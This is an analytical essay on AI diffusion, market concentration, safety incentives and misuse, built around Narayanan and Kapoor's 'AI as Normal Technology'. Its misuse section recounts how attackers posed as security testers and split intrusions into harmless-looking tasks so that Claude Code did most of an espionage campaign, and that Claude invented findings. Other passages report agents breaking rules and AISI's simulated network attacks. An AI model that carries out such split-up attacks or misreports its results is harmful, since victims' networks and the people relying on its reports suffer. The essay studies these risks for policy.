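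The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber attacks, where a short lead is most useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

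The narrowing of the gap between open and closed models may not last. The models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 lags by 6-7 months on Epoch's own cyber index.

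A later general comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026. "Within months" therefore fairly describes the released models, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

A lag of a few months matters more when the frontier moves faster. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, fitted curves to data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models trail by about 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If self-improving AI made the length double every month and followers stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be 2^4.4, or about 21. The same lead that now amounts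 to a modestly better product could then become a decisive advantage. So far, though, Mozilla finds that the gap is narrowing, with the task length of open models doubling every 3.9 months.

### How many developers, and how large

In Epoch's scores from late May 2026, at least four developers were within five points of the top: the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The margins of error for their best models overlap, so their order means little. At least seven developers were within ten points, including the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Europe also has a contender, the French company Mistral. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6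 Astra on a test of financial research, though one specialised test is weak evidence that a model matches the frontier in general.

A simple count of developers gives a large one the same weight as a small one. Economists correct for this with the effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four equal firms give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one of the four has 85 per cent of the market and the others have 5 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.4.

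The effective number of AI firms depends heavily on whether market share is measured by tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, or by revenue, because prices differ so much. AISI put the cost of processing 100 million tokens at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a market had only two suppliers, charging those prices and processing equal numbers of tokens, the effective number of firms would be 2 by tokens but 1.03 by revenue, because the more expensive supplier would receive 98.6 per cent of the revenue.

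Usage data show a shift in the same direction. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese-language article on the models companies use, reports data from OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. However, @IT got the figure third-hand, through analysts at RedMonk and a Swiss institute, and people who use a routing service are unusually willing to switch models.

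Revenue is still concentrated. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. It also reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The two figures date from months apart and leave out ChatGPT, but they are hard to reconcile with a duopoly in use. Token counts are a better guide than revenue to whose models people depend on, though revenue is more useful for judging who can pay for the next generation.

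The supply of open models also depends on a few companies staying willing to give them away. @IT reports that Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, that Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. Developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. China's government supports its main open developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. In July 2026 the White House hinted at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. The US government then declined to impose a ban, according to Mozilla. A change of policy by either government could quickly reduce the number of open models available.

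### Where control can sit

Narayanan and Kapoor do not locate power only in the companies that build models. They list five levels at which somebody can control an AI system, from the most centralised to the least. A hospital that uses AI to draft medical notes would involve all five:

- The government decides which medical uses need approval.
- The model developer decides how the underlying model behaves and who may use it.
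- The application developer turns the model into a note-taking product and limits what it can do.
- The deployer, here the hospital, chooses the wards, the patient records the product may open and the checks on its work.
- The user, here a doctor, corrects the draft or throws it away.

Narayanan and Kapoor want control to sit at the lowest level that can exercise it, because people lower down know the circumstances of each use and their mistakes stay local. They object to measures that move control to a higher level, such as letting a model make safety decisions on the grounds that its users can't be trusted. They also object to "AI organisations", large groups of agents that a developer would run alongside ordinary firms instead of fitting agents into those firms. They think such designs give AI systems the autonomy and resources that people worried about superintelligence fear.

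"AI as Normal Technology" also favors polycentric regulation, which divides authority among several regulators, ideally in some competition with one another, so that no single regulator's mistake or capture by industry decides the outcome. Its example is self-driving cars in the United States, where federal, state and local authorities shared the work of setting standards and gathering evidence, and companies knew they could lose their licences.

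In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that polycentric governance is difficult because it needs many decision makers to work together. They think decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have weakened the American government's ability to coordinate. A president who acts alone can move faster, which makes central control tempting even to people who would prefer shared control.

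### Many model makers, few holders of power

The number of companies that make AI models can be larger or smaller than the number of actors that hold power over AI's use. A single regulated supplier could serve thousands of firms that each decide what to do with its model. A dozen laboratories could make equally good models while one government directed all the laboratories, or while a few companies owned the computers the models ran on. If Washington and Beijing each controlled their own laboratories, the world would be bipolar however many laboratories there were.

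Concentration is easiest to see in computing power. Narayanan and Kapur mention that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. They also cite projections that investors will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, a total to which few companies or states can contribute much. Independent laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic often rent data centres from the large technology companies they compete with. Open weights do not remove this dependence. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for most users to run on their own machines, so they have to rent computing power.

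Chips weaken the contrast with uranium, because they are a physical input and few companies can make the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that export controls on chips are a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because people can reach capable models through open weights and online services. But this access does not show that someone who rents both the model and the machines has power independent of their owners.

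But more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch's speculative estimate of the computing power used for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored about three points lower.

A different problem arises when many actors depend on the same model. A thousand legally independent hospitals and banks can still fail together if their software runs on it. The risk of this kind of failure depends more on the effective number of models in use than on the number of firms that use them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to the worms of the 2000s, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer because so many ran Microsoft Windows. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. Fear of going out of business normally makes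 a company careful, but they concede that this is little comfort if the company's failure could also destroy civilisation.

### How competition could end in lock-in

For now, customers can protect themselves by switching suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur describe selling access to models as an unusually pure case of the Bertrand paradox, in which firms that sell the same product undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. At least three laboratories make similar models, benchmarks let buyers compare them, and routing software makes it easy to switch.

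Narayanan and Kapur think this competition is too fierce to last in its present form. To recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years at a net profit margin of 5 per cent, already more than airlines usually earn, the laboratories and their partners would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of today's world output. Narayanan and Kapur see two alternatives. One is monopoly, which they consider unlikely because they expect the frontier to stay competitive. The other is to sell products and services built on the models, because customers find these much harder to leave than the models themselves.

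They describe several ways in which this could bind customers:

- An AI system accumulates a company's documents, past conversations and working procedures, which are difficult to move elsewhere.
- Long contracts and prepaid credit penalise a customer that leaves. Microsoft and Google can also bundle AI with office software that firms already buy.
- Workers lose the skill of doing a task unaided, or grow attached to one model's manner. Users' protests forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.
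- A marketplace of add-ons could make a popular platform more useful still, though OpenAI's attempt at one failed.

A supplier whose customers depend on it could charge for results, such as a share of the costs saved, and keep more of the value. Narayanan and Kapur worry most about "digital workers", AI agents that join a company's teams and learn how everything is done. If the company can't move what the agent has learned, they write, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They consider Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, perhaps the first digital worker released by a major AI company.

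AI laboratories may struggle to lock in customers, because much of the valuable data sits in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which the laboratories can't easily reach, and experienced buyers will demand the right to take their data elsewhere. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo think most of the value will go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that apply models. Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, expects lock-in to come mainly through alliances such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic.

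Lock-in complicates the original forecast. Slow adoption was supposed to prevent any laboratory from turning a lead into power, because rivals would catch up while customers were still reorganising. But if customers reorganise around one supplier's agents, they may stay with it to avoid repeating that slow and costly work. A hospital that can't change suppliers has also lost much of its control to the model developer. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor warned mainly that nonproliferation policy would concentrate control in this way. By 2026 Narayanan saw ordinary commerce doing so too.

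### A prediction or an aim of policy

Evidence from 2026 supports the prediction that many developers will make good models. It is much less certain that the organisations using those models will stay independent, and on this question Narayanan and his co-authors mostly write about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapur think competition authorities in the United States and Britain have so far looked mainly at chips, data centres and models, and not enough at the products built on them. They want rules on portability, common technical standards and openness about switching costs before lock-in becomes harder to undo, which implies that markets cannot be relied on to keep power divided.

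Narayanan and Kapoor judge that most of their policy recommendations would help even if AI turned out not to be normal technology. The exceptions are the measures that disperse power: competition through open releases, wide access for defenders and multiple regulators. These could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

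The forecasters' low estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on power staying divided among many actors. They assume that when a company is careless with AI, the damage stays limited and customers can switch to another supplier. Where one supplier has become too large or too deeply embedded for this to hold, they propose decentralisation, which governments would still have to bring about.

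## Accidents and competition over safety

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent many AI accidents but not all of them, and they want safety regulation to address the rest. Customers can leave a careless supplier only if they can tell that it is careless, and most buyers of AI cannot, just as passengers on a nineteenth-century steamboat could not judge the state of its boiler. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, companies neglect safety when other people bear the cost of an accident, and competition pushes careful companies to do the same until regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves.

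### When a company pays for safety

Consider an invented company that uses AI to control the valves in chemical plants. Human oversight of the system costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. On average it prevents 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million of losses a year, well above its cost. But the company compares the $2 million only with the losses it would have to pay for itself:

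- If the company bears the whole loss, oversight saves it $5 million, so it keeps the oversight.
- If it bears 20 per cent, and neighbours and taxpayers bear the rest, oversight saves it only $1 million, so it drops the oversight.
- If a new rule raises its share to 50 per cent, oversight saves it $2.5 million, so it brings the oversight back.

In general, a company pays for oversight when s × Δp × L > c, where s is the company's share of the loss, Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of oversight. In the example, the company pays when its share is more than 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent.

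Competition makes a low share more dangerous. A rival that drops oversight can use the $2 million a year it saves to cut prices, and if customers can't see the difference, the careful company loses business. Game-theory models of racing AI developers, such as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, give a similar result, and the danger often grows as more teams compete.

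Liability law raises the company's share of the loss, but only after an accident. Inspectors and licensing authorities can act earlier. The company that bears 20 per cent of the loss must face another $1 million in expected costs before oversight is worth buying. If its licence is worth $100 million, a regulator can impose that cost by making the company more than one percentage point likelier to lose the licence when it drops oversight. Labels and certificates work through customers by showing them which suppliers are careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies raced to cut safety in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation, and that regulators have long experience stopping such races.

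A Canadian tribunal has already applied the principle to a chatbot. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, so it refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. If the airline had won, it would have borne almost none of the cost of its chatbot's errors.

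The mechanism also requires the company to know how much its oversight lowers the risk. If the chemical company's managers believed oversight lowered the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, they would expect it to save $1.5 million and would drop it even with full liability.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main test of the argument. In April 2025 they compared four companies and found that the safer ones had done better in the market. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and led the field. The other three had taken more risks:

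- Cruise expanded aggressively. California suspended its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed what was left of Cruise in 2025.
- Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber sold the unit two years later. In 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its own app in Austin and Atlanta.
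- Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as test drivers. In June 2025 Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin, with an employee in each car to monitor it. That August a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash on Tesla, whose driver-assistance system had been in use. The company's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

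The Tesla verdict, which the company contested, shows that a court can make a company pay for far more than its share of the harm from one accident. Such awards help make up for the accidents that never reach a court.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of Waymo's success, since Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. That explanation is plausible for Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and Alphabet's wealth may explain both why Waymo could afford to be careful and why it survived.

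In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a pupil was crossing the street. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

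A second problem appeared on freeways. Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to company filings covered in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from its freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company then stopped using freeways throughout the United States.

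Waymo also filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns the closed lanes. The other followed a collision in May, when a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then drove into another vehicle.

These events support the claim that regulators can make unsafe driving expensive. California acted on the closed lanes before anyone was injured, which a liability lawsuit could not have done. But good incentives don't guarantee safety, because a company may be willing to pay for it without knowing how to achieve it. Waymo had strong reasons to fix both problems, yet violations continued after it changed the software for school buses and after it first restricted freeway driving.

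Waymo's cars share software, so a single flaw or repair can affect the whole fleet. Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 vehicles had an interim fix for the closed lanes by 11 November. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would in comparable conditions. If that is right, more people would die under a regulator that kept the cars off the road until they made no mistakes.

### Aviation, nuclear power and social media

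Aviation regulators held AI to the strict existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Even so, competition has weakened safety in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings. A US House committee later blamed, among other things, Boeing's hurry to compete with Airbus and the regulator's practice of delegating compliance checks to Boeing's own staff.

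Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear technology to argue that countries have little reason to compete by lowering safety standards. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race, but nuclear power did not, because a country that ran its reactors badly mostly endangered itself. Public backlash against nuclear power held the industry back in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most accidents with civilian AI to be local too. They concede that a government might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

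The comparison works well for cars and medical devices, which each country licenses for itself. It works less well for a general-purpose model that one company sells worldwide, since a faulty update could reach customers in a hundred countries on the same day. Even nuclear accidents can cross borders, as happened when fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their argument. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, while regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is very hard to tell whether an algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression, and researchers still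 disagree about the general effect. Road safety has also had more than a century to develop, and few people held manufacturers responsible for safety in the first decades of the car.

In terms of the earlier example, the social media company bears little of the loss because victims can't prove what caused their harm. If only one victim in ten could prove it, a company with full legal liability would bear only about 10 per cent of the loss, far below the 40 per cent at which oversight pays for itself. Some uses of AI will resemble cars, and others, such as chatbots that people treat as companions, will probably resemble social media. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence and require transparency early in each new use, because companies have little reason to document harms that nobody can trace to them.

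### How reliable AI agents are

Companies that deploy AI agents need to know how often and how badly those agents fail. Rabanser and colleagues, whose reliability study Narayanan summarised in his keynote, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times. The team left out 24 other airline tasks because they contained errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety means how often it breaks a rule, such as one against changing a booking without permission, and how much harm this could do.

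The measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An early version of the paper mistakenly scored every mixed result as zero, and the team corrected this after four readers reported it.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80 per cent, and their overall reliability, the average of their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved least on the open-ended GAIA tasks, where newer models were barely more reliable than older ones. Many agents coped well with broken tools but did poorly when someone rephrased the request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no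 better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong, which a person needs to know to decide what to check.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. The most reliable agent made 70 per cent fewer errors than the least reliable one, which was also the least accurate, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score was 58 per cent smaller. On this measure, reliability still lags, but by much less than the study's phrase "small improvements" suggests. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is also limited because they ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software and relied on a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules.

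The safety scores matter most for accidents, and Rabanser and colleagues report them separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. The worst agent broke a rule in 33 per cent of tasks and the best in 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an agent would break a rule in 10,000 of every million tasks, although most violations in the tests were not severe. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An airline has a strong reason to stop an agent that refunds too much, because it loses the money, but much less reason to stop one that overcharges, unless customers notice or a regulator checks.

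Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be required to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it is unacceptable when nobody does. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores before they let an agent work unsupervised. This would help the chemical company know what oversight achieves, though a company could also tune its agent to the tests. Good scores also would not rule out misalignment, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal consistently.

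### What incident counts can show

Counts of reported accidents are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, whose editors and contributors collect cases largely from news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* for 2025 used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The total mixes deaths with embarrassing chatbot answers, and includes deliberate misuse, such as deepfake images, as well as accidents.

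Greater public interest in AI raises the count of incidents because journalists write more about it. The count misses most failures inside companies, which rarely become public, and probably many cases reported in languages other than English. It also does not adjust for how much people use AI. If use doubled during a year in which incidents rose by 56 per cent, incidents per use would fall by 22 per cent.

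Self-driving car incidents are better documented because companies must file reports with regulators and outsiders can see the cars. A school district documented the 19 violations in Austin. No comparable outsider watches an AI agent inside a bank. Mandatory reporting, combined with data on how much the systems are used, would make it possible to tell before a major accident whether companies are cutting back on safety.

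### Accidents that good incentives do not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their owners try to prevent them. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand in time. Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

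A company that lets many AI agents act on one another's outputs at high speed may be building such a system. Fines and lawsuits can make the company spend more on safety, but Perrow warned that safety devices also add complexity. For example, an AI monitor that watches other AI agents can raise false alarms or miss the same errors they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for controlling AI amount to an indirect reply to Perrow. Designers can loosen coupling by making an agent's actions reversible, having the system fall back to a safe state when something breaks, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found organisations that ran dangerous, complex operations with very few accidents. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American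 nuclear weapons to compare their more optimistic theory with Perrow's. He found more near-disasters than the optimists would expect and sided largely with Perrow.

The normal-technology forecast is compatible with Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, because it predicts that accidents will happen and that societies will recover from them. But it would be hard to defend if a single accident could be catastrophic. Perrow judged technologies by how much damage they could do and how hard they would be to replace. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep air travel and make it safer.

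Accidents can also arise between systems that belong to different companies. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Liability works badly in such cases because, if a hundred companies each contribute a hundredth of the damage, each bears only a small share of the loss. Tests of single agents, such as those by Rabanser and colleagues, can't detect accidents of this kind.

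Narayanan and Kapoor treat the Flash Crash as evidence that regulators can adapt, since it led to new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. The breakers were useful, but they also caused the kind of problem Perrow warned about. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

Liability also fails when an accident costs more than the company owns. If the invented chemical company had only $100 million, it could pay at most 20 per cent of a $500 million loss, and it would drop oversight under any liability rule. Lawmakers can address this by requiring small companies to carry insurance. That is much harder for a company so large that its failure could damage a whole economy, because no insurer could cover the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor propose decentralisation for this case, along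 with making society better able to absorb failures.

Licensing also depends on dispersed power. California could bar Waymo from its freeways with little disruption because passengers had other ways to travel. A regulator could hardly bar an AI supplier that most of a country's hospitals and banks relied on.

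## Misuse and the choice between restricting AI and strengthening defences

Lawsuits, licences and the fear of losing customers can make a company careful, but they do little to stop someone who uses AI to cause harm on purpose. So Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that misuse is unlikely to end in catastrophe, and they acknowledge that slow diffusion does not provide one.

### Why slow adoption does not hold attackers back

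The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises "AI as Normal Technology" and finds that the economic half of its argument fits much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

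Thompson is much more worried about cyber attacks and biological weapons. AI's capabilities emerge in ways its developers do not foresee, so he thinks it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. He concludes that governments have reason to take "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as a reply to him. They agree that AI poses misuse risks. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations take years to change, but they point out that an attacker can do harm without first changing any organisation. They instead base their forecast that societies will cope with misuse on the attack–defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on societies' ability to strengthen their defences.

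The other causes of delay hardly affect attackers either. A criminal ignores regulators, may work alone and loses little when a tool fails. Suppose an AI agent breaks into 5 per cent of the networks it attacks. No hospital would use a tool that failed so often, but a criminal who tries 30 networks has a 79 per cent chance of getting into at least one, since 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79.

Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse, because defenders are organisations that have to change in order to use AI. A school needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before it can use AI to protect its network. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions adopt AI, many schools and hospitals will take years to do this, while attackers can use a new model on the day it is released.

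### Why the main defences lie outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving up their passwords, to explain why developers can't build a model that nobody can misuse. An attacker might have AI read employees' social media profiles, pick out those who have posted personal details, and write each of them a persuasive email. Marketing firms have legitimate reasons to do similar things. Using the stolen passwords is plainly a crime, but it hardly requires AI. The only evidence that the steps form an attack is in the attacker's own software, which links them together and is never shown to the model.

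A model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to honest customers, but one that agreed would help some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor think better training can't solve this problem, because the information needed to tell these users apart is outside the model. A developer could give the model more information about each user, such as past web searches, but this would violate the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. It would also give criminals a new way to steal personal data.

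"AI as Normal Technology" argues that training models to refuse harmful requests has some value because it deters casual attackers, but that the main defences should be email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and security training for staff. These defences work against a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attacks that followed this pattern. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer networks. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

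Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

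The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model often can't recognise an attack from individual requests. The attackers also relied mostly on standard open-source tools rather than new kinds of malicious software. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers lost time checking its results.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's choice between defences inside the model and defences at the victim's end does not quite cover how Anthropic stopped the campaign. Anthropic could see many requests from the same accounts, and it eventually detected the attackers from their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. It could do this because it runs its model as a service. Nobody can do the same when attackers run an open-weight model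 on their own machines, which is a disadvantage of the open releases that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it has a commercial interest in presenting Claude as powerful and useful for defence. The attackers were well-resourced professionals, so the campaign shows that AI can let a skilled group do more with fewer people. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now run similar attacks is a prediction. Attempts at misuse are evidently common, since the malware library Malpedia tags a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic with 37 group labels. The labels do not show how much harm any of those groups did.

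### Finding flaws and fixing them

For years, automated tools have found software bugs on a scale that no person could match. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes, and symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Anyone can download these tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they have strengthened security, because defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models are a real improvement, but see them as an addition to tools that already far exceeded human ability.

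Kapoor and Narayanan say attackers had a clear advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers regained ground by paying people to report flaws, automating tests, fixing problems faster and building safer browsers and operating systems, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

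This precedent is good evidence about finding flaws, but a defender also has to fix them. According to an article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws much more than the writing of fixes. Once a fix exists, each organisation still has to install it, often while keeping its systems running.

Suppose a software maker needs three weeks to write a fix and a hospital needs another 20 weeks to install it. If the software maker finds the flaw eight weeks before attackers do, the hospital is exposed for 3 + 20 − 8 = 15 weeks. If an AI system wrote the fix instantly, the hospital would still be exposed for 12 weeks. AI can favour defenders at the software maker and attackers at the hospital, so there may be no single attack–defence balance for cyber security. The argument from balance also assumes that the defenders' AI systems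 are aligned.

### Simulated attacks in 2026

The most informative tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The main test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the institute later used on open-weight models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task, in which an agent with standard hacking tools has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The agent must explore the network, obtain passwords and move between machines to reach the data, and it can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

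Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

A month later the AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance, but success on the second simulation is clearer evidence of progress.

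AISI also estimated how quickly models are progressing to longer cyber tasks, measured by the time the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates for long tasks are uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more.

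AISI concludes from these results only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. The results do not show that AI can break into well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no staff fighting back, the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and AISI gave them access to the network at the start. But many real networks are small and weakly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. An attacker could also afford many failed attempts at Claude Opus's price of about $85 for 100 million tokens.

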